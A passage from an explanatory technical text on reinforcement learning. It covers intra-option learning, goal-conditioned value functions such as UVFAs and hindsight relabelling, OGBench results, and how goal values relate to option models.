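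The advantage lasted throughout the experiment when the goal was a hallway. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

SMDP Q-learning also wastes experience. After an option runs for 20 steps, the agent makes only one update, to the value of that option in the state where it started. It learns nothing about other options that would have taken the same actions, or about an option that never ends.

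### Learning from inside an option

Intra-option learning uses each step of an option, instead of each completed run, as a training example. This works because a Markov option has no memory, so an agent halfway through one is in the same position as an agent that has just started it in that state.

Suppose the agent is running option $o$ and arrives in state $s$. The option either continues or stops, and in the second case the agent chooses the best option available. The value on arrival is

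$$U(s,o) = \big(1-\beta(s)\big)\, Q(s,o) + \beta(s) \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$$

After each primitive action, the agent updates

$$Q(s_t,o) \leftarrow Q(s_t,o) + \alpha \Big[ r_{t+1} + \gamma\, U(s_{t+1},o) - Q(s_t,o) \Big]$$

The agent applies this update to every option whose policy would have chosen the action it took, whether or not it was running that option. For example, when the agent steps right in the upper-left room, it can update the option for the right-hand hallway if that option's policy would also have chosen that action there. This off-policy learning lets the agent learn the value of options it has never executed.

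The same reasoning works for option models. The reward half uses the update

$$r(s_t,o) \leftarrow r(s_t,o) + \alpha \Big[ r_{t+1} + \gamma \big(1-\beta(s_{t+1})\big)\, r(s_{t+1},o) - r(s_t,o) \Big]$$

If the option stops in $s_{t+1}$, it collects no more reward, so only $r_{t+1}$ counts. If it continues, the agent adds its current prediction for the rest of the run. For the other half of the model, the update for each possible end state $x$ is

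$$p_\gamma(x \mid s_t,o) \leftarrow p_\gamma(x \mid s_t,o) + \alpha \Big[ \gamma \big(1-\beta(s_{t+1})\big)\, p_\gamma(x \mid s_{t+1},o) + \gamma\, \beta(s_{t+1})\, \mathbf{1}[s_{t+1}=x] - p_\gamma(x \mid s_t,o) \Big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s_{t+1}=x]$ is 1 if the agent has arrived in $x$ and 0 otherwise.

With these updates, the agent again bootstraps at every step, so information about a reward moves back through an option only one state at a time, whereas SMDP Q-learning carries it from the end of the option to the start in one update. Intra-option learning makes up for this with many more updates.

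### How much faster is it?

Sutton and colleagues compared the two approaches to learning option models in the rooms. They gave the agent the eight hallway options but not their models. The task had no goal, and at each decision the agent chose at random among the four primitive actions and the two available hallway options. Each pair of state and action had its own average reward, drawn at random between $-1$ and 0, with some noise added on each step.

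The SMDP method updated an option's model only after the agent had run that option to its end. The intra-option method updated the models of all consistent options after every step. Sutton and colleagues measured the average and the largest error over the states in each initiation set, then averaged these over the eight options and 30 repetitions. The intra-option method learned significantly faster. Only about a third of the agent's choices were hallway options, so the SMDP method could not learn from much of the experience. Sutton and colleagues tried four step sizes for each method and also ran the SMDP method with exact sample averages, which should give its best possible performance, so the comparison was fair to it.

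Intra-option learning also helped with learning option values. In *Intra-Option Learning about Temporally Abstract Actions*, Sutton, Precup and Singh first had an agent choose only primitive actions, at random. Its estimates for all eight hallway options approached the true values, although it never ran any of the options. SMDP Q-learning could have learned nothing about the options from this data. When the agent could choose hallway options as well, intra-option learning reduced the errors in the value estimates faster than SMDP Q-learning or a variant that also updated the primitive actions taken during each option.

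*A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (Kotamreddy and Machado, 2025) separates this benefit from better exploration. Its options are derived from the way an agent's movements spread through an environment. During training, the agent took only primitive actions but updated the option values at every step. A test after each episode measured how quickly the agent reached the goal when it could also use the options, so any benefit had to come from the learned values. The agent made faster early progress with these options than with options that lead to doorways, but it sometimes kept to a poor route for longer.

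Kotamreddy and Machado also compared agents that learned option values with agents that used the same options only to explore. When the agents stored values in tables, learning option values helped in nearly all the layouts tested. When they used neural networks with images as input, it helped slightly in a grid of nine rooms and made no difference in a grid of four.

### When intra-option learning converges

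Sutton and colleagues prove that one-step intra-option Q-learning converges to $Q^*_O$ for every option, whichever options the agent runs during learning. The options must be Markov and have deterministic policies, and the agent must take every primitive action in every state infinitely often. As with ordinary Q-learning, the step sizes must shrink on a suitable schedule.

The proof shows that each update reduces the error on average. Let $e$ be the largest error in any current estimate $Q(s,o)$. The value on arrival, $U$, is a weighted average of one such estimate and the largest estimate in the same state. Neither is wrong by more than $e$, so $U$ isn't either. The target discounts $U$ by $\gamma$, so each update moves an estimate towards a target whose expected error is at most $\gamma e$.

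The theorem requires deterministic policies because they make it clear which options to update, namely those whose policies would have chosen the action the agent took. A stochastic policy would have chosen that action only with some probability. Sutton and colleagues (2022) handle this with importance sampling, which weights each update by the action's probability under the option's policy divided by its probability under the agent's behaviour. If the agent picks each of four actions with probability 0.25, an action that the option would take with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 3.6, and one that it would take with probability 0.02 gets 0.08. The researchers used this method to learn the model of a hallway option from 50,000 random steps in a two-room grid.

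The Markov condition excludes options with a time-out, so the agent has to run them to the end before it can learn about them. In practice, intra-option learning may still work when the condition is not met, though the theorem does not guarantee it. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) applies the method to automated driving, using a store of past interactions, and reports that it also worked well for some options whose policies were not always Markov.

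Proofs of convergence in the limit also don't show how long learning takes. *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) proved the first convergence rates for agents that use options to maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted return. For versions of both methods, the expected squared error falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of rounds of updates. An agent that learns only when options end must also estimate how long each option lasts, which adds another source of error. The proofs assume that every round updates every option in every state, so they do not directly cover an agent that learns only from the states it visits.

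## Goal-conditioned value functions: one function for many goals

The agent in the four rooms had eight hallway options, each with its own policy. To reach any cell, it would need another option for each one, and its estimates for one cell would not improve those for a neighboring cell. A goal-conditioned value function takes the goal as an input, so one function covers every cell. It is written $V(s,g)$, or $Q(s,a,g)$ when it also takes an action. The agent can then pursue any goal by choosing the action with the highest value for that goal, which is the simplest kind of goal-conditioned policy.

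### A value for every state, action and goal

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced DG learning for agents whose goals keep changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination after every trip. The agent keeps a table of numbers $DG(s,a,g)$, short for "distance to goal". Each number estimates how many steps the agent needs on average to get from $s$ to $g$ if it starts with action $a$ and then takes the best route. There is no reward function. The distance is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies

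$$DG^*(s,a,g) = 1 + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \min_{a'} DG^*(s',a',g)$$

After each step from $s$ to $s'$, the agent updates

$$DG(s,a,g) \leftarrow DG(s,a,g) + \alpha \Big[ 1 + \min_{a'} DG(s',a',g) - DG(s,a,g) \Big]$$

This update is valid for any $g$, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. When an agent in the corridor steps right from cell 40 to cell 41, it learns that cell 41 is one step from cell 40, and it can also revise its estimated distance from cell 40 to cell 50, cell 100 and every other cell. Kaelbling called this all-goals updating. *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper from the same year, reports that when goals changed, all-goals updating needed about a tenth of the data that conventional Q-learning did.

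The table grows with the square of the number of states. A 10 by 10 grid with four actions needs 40,000 entries, compared with 400 for Q-learning with one fixed goal. With a million states, the table would need four trillion. Like any table, it also cannot generalise from one goal to another.

### Horde: a separate learner for each goal

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) uses function approximation but learns a separate value function for each goal. It runs many learners, called demons, in parallel on one robot. Each demon learns the value function defined by its own policy, pseudo-reward, and rules for when to stop and what the final state is worth. Some demons only make predictions, such as how many time steps remain before the robot hits an obstacle. Others learn a policy that maximises their pseudo-reward.

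In one experiment, the robot spun on the spot at random while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. All eight did nearly as well as possible after 100,000 time steps, or just under three hours. A single demon that controlled the robot during its own training needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. The time saved grows with the number of demons, because they all learn from the same experience.

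However, they need extra memory and computation. The demons in this experiment shared input features but had separate weights, so a demon for a new goal would have to learn its weights from scratch.

### Universal value function approximators

Schaul and colleagues replaced the separate demons with a single network, which they called a universal value function approximator (UVFA). The network computes $V(s,g;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and training brings this close to the optimal value of $s$ for every goal $g$. In principle, a goal can be any pseudo-reward function, but in most of their experiments it is a single state. The pseudo-reward and the discount are then

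$$R_g(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \gamma_g(s') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s' = g \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The zero discount means that nothing after the goal counts. Without it, an agent that could stay at the goal would collect a reward of 1 at every step. With it, the agent collects 1 at most once, so the optimal value is

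$$V^*_g(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T-1}\big]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps until the agent first reaches $g$, and the term counts as zero if it never does. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal that is always five steps away has a value of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. If the agent reaches it in five steps half the time and otherwise never, the value is 0.33, whereas the expected number of steps is infinite.

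The two measures can also rank routes differently. Suppose one route always takes ten steps, and another takes either two or 20 with equal probability. The second takes 11 on average, so DG learning ranks the first higher. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the second has a value of 0.52 and the first only 0.39, because arriving eight steps earlier adds more discounted value than arriving ten steps later removes.

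The simplest UVFA feeds the state and the goal together into one network. Schaul and colleagues had more success with a two-stream design, in which one network turns the state into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$ and another turns the goal into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The value is the dot product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If goals are themselves states, the two networks can share their first layers, so what the agent learns about a state as a starting point also helps when that state is the goal.

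This design allows faster training in two stages:

1. Arrange the known values in a matrix with one row per state and one column per goal. Then find a short list of numbers for each row and each column, such that their dot products approximate the entries. This stage ignores what the states and goals look like.
2. Train the state network to produce the row lists and the goal network to produce the column lists.

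In a small gridworld with two rooms, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network at once. Schaul and colleagues give a range of 10 to 100 times in their slides on the work.

Short lists are enough because the values for different goals have much in common. In a four-room grid, lists of three numbers captured much of the pattern in these values. One number appeared to separate the middle of a room from its corners, and the other two appeared to encode which room it was. Policies based on short lists were close to optimal even when the values were inexact.

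### How well does a UVFA handle new goals?

In most of these experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave the network correct values for some pairs of states and goals, so they tested generalisation separately from reinforcement learning. They scored policies on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is optimal.

The UVFA generalized more easily to goals similar to those it was trained on. After training on a random half of the goals in a one-room grid, it gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, Schaul and colleagues trained it on goals in three of four rooms and tested it on goals in the fourth. Policy quality was 24% (± 8 points), so the agent did better than chance but was far from reliable. The fourth room was not entirely new, since training had included its cells as starting states.

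A UVFA is also useful as a starting point for further training. In a three-room grid, a network already trained on other goals performed well on new goals after 1,000 samples, while a network trained from scratch needed 100,000.

The largest experiment used the video game Ms. Pacman. Each goal was to eat a particular pellet, identified by its screen coordinates. The researchers trained 150 demons from screen images, then used the values from 29 of them to train a UVFA. For five pellets outside the training set, the UVFA's value maps resembled those of demons trained directly on these pellets, but the researchers compared the maps only visually. The only evidence about behaviour came from preliminary tests, in which they described policy quality as "decent" without giving measurements. The experiment is evidence that a UVFA can generalise values to new goals from images, but it does not establish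 how well an agent would play using those values.

Schaul and colleagues also trained a UVFA by Q-learning, which combined bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation. Training was often unstable. Smaller learning rates sometimes helped, as did replacing the dot product with a function of the distance between the two lists. With that change, the UVFA generalised well if training covered at least a quarter of the state–goal pairs, though policy quality never reached 100%.

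### Turning failures into examples

An agent that rarely reaches its goal receives a reward of zero almost every time. All-goals updating solves this in a small world, but with millions of goals, a randomly chosen one will almost never match the state the agent has just reached. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, stores each trajectory and replays it with the original goal replaced by a state the agent reached later in the same trajectory.

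Suppose an agent in the corridor sets out for cell 100 but only wanders through cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 before its time runs out. It can relabel this trajectory with cell 3 as the goal:

| Step | Pseudo-reward, goal 100 | Pseudo-reward, goal 3 | Learned value of the step, goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
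| 2 → 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the values after repeated Q-learning on these five steps with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first step has the value of a direct three-step route, even though the agent took five steps, because Q-learning uses the best next action and so ignores the detour. What the values mean depends on the learning rule, since relabelling only supplies the examples, and with Q-learning they estimate the return from the best possible behaviour.

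Relabelling works only if the agent can compute the pseudo-reward for the new goal and the environment behaves the same whatever the goal is. It can also bias the values when outcomes are random. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent to exit A, B or C with equal probability. If the agent relabels each run with the exit it happened to reach, the teleporter leads to A in every example for goal A. The learned value of entering the teleporter for goal A is then close to 1, when it should be about a third. Choosing goals without regard to the outcome avoids this bias, but then too many of the pseudo-rewards are zero again.

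*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) returns to updating several goals at every step. It divides a robot's task into subgoals and trains a value function for all of them on every transition. The policy takes only the state as input and learns to maximise a weighted sum of the subgoal values. In experiments, it never did worse than policies that take the current subgoal as input, and often did better. Saxena and colleagues conclude that subgoals help mainly by improving the value estimates, and that the policy often does not need them. However, their agent learns one task with a fixed list of subgoals, so it cannot pursue a new goal on request.

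### Contrastive learning of goal values

Contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats value estimation as a classification problem. Given a recorded state $s$ and action $a$, a network learns to distinguish a state that came later in the same trajectory from one drawn at random from the data. The later state lies $k$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, so nearer states appear more often.

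The network gives each candidate goal a score $f(s,a,g)$, which can be a dot product as in the two-stream UVFA. If real and random examples are equally common, the best possible score satisfies

$$e^{f(s,a,g)} = \frac{p_\gamma(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The numerator is the probability of drawing $g$ as a future of $s$ and $a$, and the denominator, $p(g)$, is the probability of drawing it at random. Suppose a doorway makes up 1% of the random states, 5% of the futures after a step right and 2% of those after a step left. The ratios are 5 and 2, so stepping right is the better way to reach the doorway. For a single goal, $p(g)$ is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. To compare different goals, the agent would have to multiply each ratio by $p(g)$.

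These values describe the behaviour that produced the data, which may be far from the best. In the corridor example, cell 3 counts as five steps from cell 0 because the path includes the detour. The values also count every visit to a goal, while a UVFA counts only the first. The agent improves on the recorded behaviour once, by choosing the actions that score best.

The method doesn't bootstrap, so it avoids accumulated errors but cannot combine trajectories. If one trajectory leads from A to B and another from B to C, C never appears as a future of A. The network could then give A and C a high score only by generalising.

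### What OGBench measures

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that makes such differences visible. It covers offline learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The recordings contain no rewards, and the agent has to learn to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. In the 85 datasets, simulated robots walk through mazes, push a ball, move cubes or press buttons, and a drawing program fills a grid. Each task has five pairs of start and goal, and the score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

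Park and colleagues tested six methods. The results below leave out one, which only imitates the recorded actions and did poorly on all of these tasks.

| Task | Implicit V-learning | Implicit Q-learning | Quasimetric RL | Contrastive RL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 72 | 71 | 88 | 95 | 96 |
| Same robot, large maze | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Same robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 14 | 16 | 65 |
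| Same robot, large maze, short recordings | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Robot arm, one cube | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Robot arm, four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot arm, 3 × 3 button puzzle | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |

The two implicit methods bootstrap and approximate the best behaviour by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. Quasimetric RL learns values as distances, and HIQL generates subgoals. HIQL leads in the mazes, but implicit Q-learning is far ahead on one cube and the small puzzle.

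The short recordings test whether a method can join trajectories, which Park and colleagues call goal stitching. Each recording covers at most four maze cells, so the agent has to combine up to eight recordings. Contrastive RL fell from 83% to 11% in the large maze, as expected from its definition. When a simple moving point replaced the robot, contrastive RL fell from 29% to zero in the medium maze, while implicit V-learning rose from 63% to 70%.

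OGBench also has mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. With the moving point, quasimetric RL scored 86% in the ordinary large maze but 4% in a teleporter maze of the same size. The method assumes that actions have predictable results, so it treats a lucky exit as guaranteed.

### Results in 2026

Researchers have since made the hardest tasks harder and collected much more data for them. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* compares 14 methods on five such tasks. One is its own method, DCRL, which learns the values of short trajectory pieces before those of long ones. The table shows four of the methods. SHARSA is a two-level method that chooses subgoals.

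| Task | One-step TD | Contrastive RL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 3 | 62 | 42 | 93 |
| 4 × 5 button puzzle | 19 | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 × 6 button puzzle | 13 | 0 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 20 | 22 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 11 | 17 | 55 | 64 |

These scores are not comparable with those from 2024, because the datasets are labelled as holding 100 million or a billion transitions. More data may explain why contrastive RL now scores 62% in the giant humanoid maze, but the standard deviation between training runs was 42 points, so it is still very unreliable.

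The puzzle results are good evidence of generalisation over goals. Pressing a button changes its colour and the colours of its neighbours, and the 4 × 6 puzzle has almost 17 million button states. The original dataset for this puzzle came from random presses, yet the agent has to produce specific patterns, some of which take more than 20 presses.

The cube tasks remain difficult for DCRL. SHARSA does better on them, even though they take fewer steps than the giant maze, so the number of steps is not the only thing that makes a task hard for DCRL. DCRL also assumes predictable dynamics, and these five tasks do not test it on random dynamics.

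Besides its many-goal tasks, OGBench has versions with a single fixed goal and an ordinary reward, and much recent work on offline learning uses these. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), for example, uses them because an older benchmark, D4RL, had become too easy by 2024. Scores on these versions measure how well a method learns one task from recorded data, but not how well it generalises over goals.

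### Why distant goals are hard

Discounting shrinks the value of a distant goal, as it did in the corridor. It also shrinks the differences in value between neighbouring states. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal 1,000 steps away has a value of about 0.00004, and moving one step closer raises that value by only 1%. Many methods instead give a reward of $-1$ per step until the agent reaches the goal, but all distant goals then have values close to $-100$, and the differences are just as hard to detect.

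A higher discount factor helps only partly. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same goal has a value of 0.37, but one step changes that value by about 0.0004. If the network's errors are around 0.01, states must be about 27 steps apart for their values to differ by as much as the error.

*Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) analyses this signal-to-noise ratio when the reward for reaching the goal comes late. Under a simplified model of the errors, it derives a bound that depends on the delay. The result describes one way learning can fail, but does not prove that goal-conditioned methods fail in general.

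An agent could tolerate inaccurate values as long as they were in the right order. Along the best route to a goal, each state should have a higher value than the one before. *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this order consistency and tests it for HIQL on near-optimal routes in four long tasks. When the goal was beyond a certain distance, the learned values often rose and fell along the route. If a good subgoal has a lower value than the agent's current state, the agent learns to avoid it, even though it is closer to the goal.

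According to *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), giant mazes need a discount factor above 0.995 for information about the goal to reach the whole maze. But as the factor approached 1, ordinary networks trained with implicit V-learning lost the correct order, and in some cases their order was no better than random. Networks built to represent distances kept the order better, though they also got worse in difficult mazes.

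Bootstrapping errors also build up with distance, as in the combination lock, and the order of learning can matter a lot. Reversing DCRL's order, so that it learned long pieces before short ones, cut its success in the giant humanoid maze from 93% to 18%.

### Choosing the goal space

The designer of a goal-conditioned agent has to decide what counts as a goal. OGBench uses complete states, so nobody has to specify which features matter, and every recorded state can serve as a goal. But a complete state of the four-legged robot includes all its joint angles, while success in the maze depends only on its position, so the network has to learn to ignore the rest. OGBench also offers versions in which the goal contains only the relevant features, which lets researchers study this difficulty separately.

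A smaller goal space is easier to learn but leaves out differences that may matter later. If a goal specifies only a position, the robot may arrive off balance and still succeed. Saxena and colleagues similarly point out that the way a robot arm completes one subgoal can make the next one harder. For continuous quantities such as position, the designer also has to choose how close counts as success, since the agent will almost never hit a point exactly. A wider tolerance gives the agent more successes to learn from but makes its behaviour less precise.

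Another approach is to use fewer goals. In her companion paper, Kaelbling divided a grid into regions around landmarks, and the agent learned distances only to cells in its own region and to neighbouring landmarks. The agent learned faster at first than it did with the full table and needed less memory, but its final routes were somewhat longer.

An agent can also learn a compressed description of its goals. In *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) point out that HIQL groups subgoals by their values. A subgoal ten steps to the left and one ten steps to the right require opposite actions but can have the same value. They instead group subgoals by the actions required to reach them, and report better results on tasks with many state variables.

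The form of the input can change which method scores higher. In OGBench's giant maze with the four-legged robot, HIQL scored 65% and contrastive RL 16% when states and goals were lists of numbers. When both were images, HIQL scored 6% and contrastive RL 47%.

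## Turning a goal into an option, and what is lost

A goal-conditioned value function has no rules for starting or stopping, but an agent can add them and so treat each goal as an option. Schaul and colleagues describe how to do this for any goal $g$. The option's policy takes the action with the highest value for $g$, and the option stops when the agent reaches $g$:

$$\pi_g(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a,g) \qquad \beta_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s = g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

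Schaul and colleagues call the behaviour derived from a goal-conditioned value function a universal option, because one function supplies the behaviour for every goal. An agent that has learned only $V(s,g)$ needs a one-step model to find the best action.

The agent also needs an initiation set. The simplest choice is to let every option start anywhere, as in the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But if there is no route to $g$, an option that stops only at $g$ will run until the episode ends. A planner would also have to consider every goal in every state.

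Alternatively, the option could start only where $V(s,g)$ is above some threshold. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.5 lets the option start at most seven steps from the goal. In *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022), each subgoal instead has its own initiation set, which the agent can learn, and the agent plans to reach a subgoal only from states in that set.

A low $V$, like a low entry in an option model, can mean either a long route or an unlikely arrival, so a threshold on $V$ does not separate distance from reliability. *A Value Function Space Approach for Hierarchical Planning* (2024) removes the effect of distance by setting the discount factor to 1. The optimal value is then the probability of reaching the goal, but it no longer indicates how long the agent will take.

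### From an option back to a value

Translating in the other direction requires finding a goal that the option serves. In 1999, Sutton and colleagues proposed that the designer choose a set of end states and give each end state $x$ a subgoal value $z(x)$, which measures how desirable it is to stop there. The option stops whenever it enters one of these states, and nowhere else. Its policy should maximise the reward collected on the way plus the subgoal value at the end, both discounted.

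Q-learning can find such a policy with one change. When a step leads to an end state, the target is $r_{t+1} + \gamma z(s_{t+1})$, with no estimate of what happens afterwards. Sutton and colleagues used this method to learn the eight hallway options. For each option, the subgoal value was 1 at the target hallway and 0 at all other states outside the room, including the room's other hallway. The agent moved at random and received no rewards, and its estimates reliably approached the correct values.

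The value of an option $o$ for a subgoal follows directly from its option model:

$$V_z^o(s) = r(s,o) + \sum_x p_\gamma(x \mid s,o)\, z(x)$$

Suppose there is no reward along the way, and let $z$ be 1 at the goal $g$ and 0 at every other end state. The option's value is then $p_\gamma(g \mid s,o)$, the model's entry for ending at $g$.

A UVFA's value differs from this entry by one factor of the discount. Schaul and colleagues give the pseudo-reward for the step that reaches the goal, so a goal that is always $k$ steps away has the value $\gamma^{k-1}$. Sutton and colleagues discount the subgoal value by that last step as well, which gives $\gamma^k$. For an option $o_g$ that stops only at $g$, the two are related by

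$$p_\gamma(g \mid s,o_g) = \gamma\, V(s,g)$$

Schaul and colleagues therefore suggest that a UVFA could serve as a universal option model, which does not fix the reward function in advance.

The equation holds only if $V(s,g)$ is the true value of the policy that the option follows. Errors in a learned value become errors in the planner's predictions. In the earlier teleporter example, relabelling gave a value close to 1 for an exit that the agent reaches only a third of the time. A planner using that value would expect to reach the exit almost every time.

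### What the goal value leaves out

Suppose an option heads for a door D. Each step gives a reward of $-1$, and the discount factor is 0.9. The option usually reaches D, but sometimes it leaves through a side exit X and stops there.

| Where the option ends | Probability | Steps | Entry in the option model | Discounted reward on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door D | 0.8 | 3 | $0.8 \times 0.9^3 = 0.583$ | $-2.71$ |
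| Side exit X | 0.2 | 2 | $0.2 \times 0.9^2 = 0.162$ | $-1.90$ |

The reward half of the model is the average of the last column, weighted by probability, which is $-2.548$. Let D be worth 10 to the agent. Let X be worth $-5$, because the only way on from X is a four-step walk back to D through a region with heavy penalties. The option is then worth

$$-2.548 + 0.5832 \times 10 + 0.162 \times (-5) = 2.474$$

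A goal-conditioned value for D treats X differently. X is not the goal, so the agent keeps trying and reaches D after six steps in total. With the 1999 convention, the goal value is

$$0.8 \times 0.9^3 + 0.2 \times 0.9^6 = 0.689$$

(With the UVFA convention, it is 0.766.) The goal value is higher than the model's entry for D because it also counts the late arrivals. A designer could make the two agree by ending the pursuit of D at X, lowering the goal value to 0.583. But neither number contains information about X or the rewards on the way.

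If a planner multiplied 0.689 by the value of D, it would estimate the option's value as 6.89 instead of 2.474. The goal value also stays the same when the rewards change. If each step of the walk back from X gave the usual reward of $-1$, X would be worth 3.12 and the option 3.79, but the goal value would still be 0.689.

The option model's entry for X, 0.162, depends on how often and how soon the agent ends up at X while heading for D. The planner can't use the goal-conditioned value for X in its place, because that value is for an agent trying to reach X. If the agent could reliably get there in two steps, the value would be 0.81.

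To recover the full option model, the agent needs one value for each end state and one for the reward, all computed for the policy that heads for D. Intra-option model learning estimates these values. Value functions can therefore represent everything in an option model, but only if the agent learns more than one value per goal.

A richer definition of a goal would also help. Klissarov and colleagues define a goal as a vector with its own reward function and a rule for when to continue pursuing it. Under that definition, a goal could assign 10 to D and $-5$ to X and stop at both. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) similarly represents a subgoal as a list of values, one for reaching each state. But a network that takes such goals as input has to generalise over a much larger space, and many goal-conditioned methods use states as goals.

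### What a single goal state expresses badly

Some tasks require the agent to maintain a condition. *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025) contrasts a maze, where the task ends when the agent reaches the goal, with balancing a pole, which has to stay at its target position until the episode ends. If the agent earns a pseudo-reward only on first arrival, it has no reason to keep the pole there. The designer could instead give a pseudo-reward of 1 for every step at the target. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying there forever would be worth 10, so the value would no longer be a discounted probability of arrival. Reaching the goal would no longer end the behaviour, so the agent would need a separate stopping rule, which an option already has.

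Time limits are also difficult to express. Suppose a robot has ten steps to reach a charger. One route always takes 12 steps, and another takes five steps half the time but otherwise never arrives. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the UVFA values are about 0.90 for the first route and 0.48 for the second, so the robot would choose the route that is always too slow. A semi-Markov option can count steps and stop after ten, but choosing the right route still requires a policy trained to account for the limit. Goal-conditioned methods can handle time limits by adding the remaining time to the policy's input, as LEAP (2019) does.

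A goal may also cover several states that are not equally useful for what comes next. For example, a robot may reach the right position but be off balance. Subgoal values can give the better posture a higher value, but someone has to supply those values or the agent has to learn them.

Serris and colleagues address this problem by giving the policy two goals at once. The agent earns a reward for reaching each one, so it learns to reach the first in a way that lets it go on to the second. They tested this on navigation and pole-balancing tasks, using a hand-built planner to supply the sequence of goals. They compared four agents whose policies took different goals as input: the final goal only, the current goal only, the current and next goals, and the current and final goals. In most cases, the agent with the current and next goals learned most reliably and from the least data. They suggest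 this is because information about value has a shorter distance to travel. They also warn that looking two goals ahead may not be enough in complex cases.

Instructions such as "fetch the key, then open the door, and never touch the lava" depend on the order of events, so no single goal state captures them. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) replaces the goal with a finite automaton, a small diagram of stages that records which parts of the task remain. The automaton moves to a new stage when a relevant event occurs. The agent earns 1 if it reaches an accepting stage, $-1$ if it reaches a rejecting one, and 0 otherwise. The policy takes the environment's state and the remaining task as input.

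Yalcinkaya and colleagues argue that this is better than planning a path through the automaton and passing each step to an ordinary goal-conditioned policy, because such a policy pursues its current goal without regard to later ones. They also prove that the problem is learnable in a formal sense if the underlying environment is. The automaton makes behaviour depend on what has happened since the option began, so the option is semi-Markov unless the state includes the automaton's current stage. An automaton could treat leaving through X as a failure, but it would not account for the environment's rewards on the way to D.

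### Subtasks that respect the reward

A planner could avoid some of these problems by learning a full option model for each goal. The model would include the side exits and the rewards, but the option's policy would still be the one that reaches the goal fastest. If that route incurs large penalties, the planner can learn from an accurate model only that the option is a poor choice.

In a 2022 paper, Sutton and colleagues tested how much this matters for planning. They proposed reward-respecting subtasks, in which an option maximises the environment's own reward plus a stopping value. The stopping value is based on the estimated value of the state where the option stops, with a bonus for states that have a chosen feature. Without the bonus, the subtask would approximate the main task and probably add nothing new.

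In a grid where the chosen feature is being in the hallway, the value of stopping there is a number called the bonus weight. The value of stopping in any other cell is that cell's current estimated value in the main task. The option stops wherever stopping appears at least as good as continuing, so the designer does not have to specify the end states in advance.

The first experiment used two rooms joined by a hallway, with the start in one room and the goal in the other. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The direct route from the start to the hallway crossed a region where each step gave a reward of −1. All other steps gave 0, and the discount factor was 0.99. The best route went around the region and had a return of about 0.843.

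Sutton and colleagues trained two options for reaching the hallway. The reward-respecting option, with a bonus weight of 1, went around the negative-reward region, while the shortest-path option went straight through it. They then learned models of both options and the four primitive actions, and planned by value iteration using the primitive actions plus one of the two options.

Planning eventually found the best policy in every case, but it was much faster with the reward-respecting option. The shortest-path option made planning slower than using primitive actions alone. Sutton and colleagues suggest this may be because adding an option raised the number of predictions per update from four to five, and because the shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route. The reward-respecting option also required a fifth prediction, so the extra computation alone cannot explain the difference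 between the two options.

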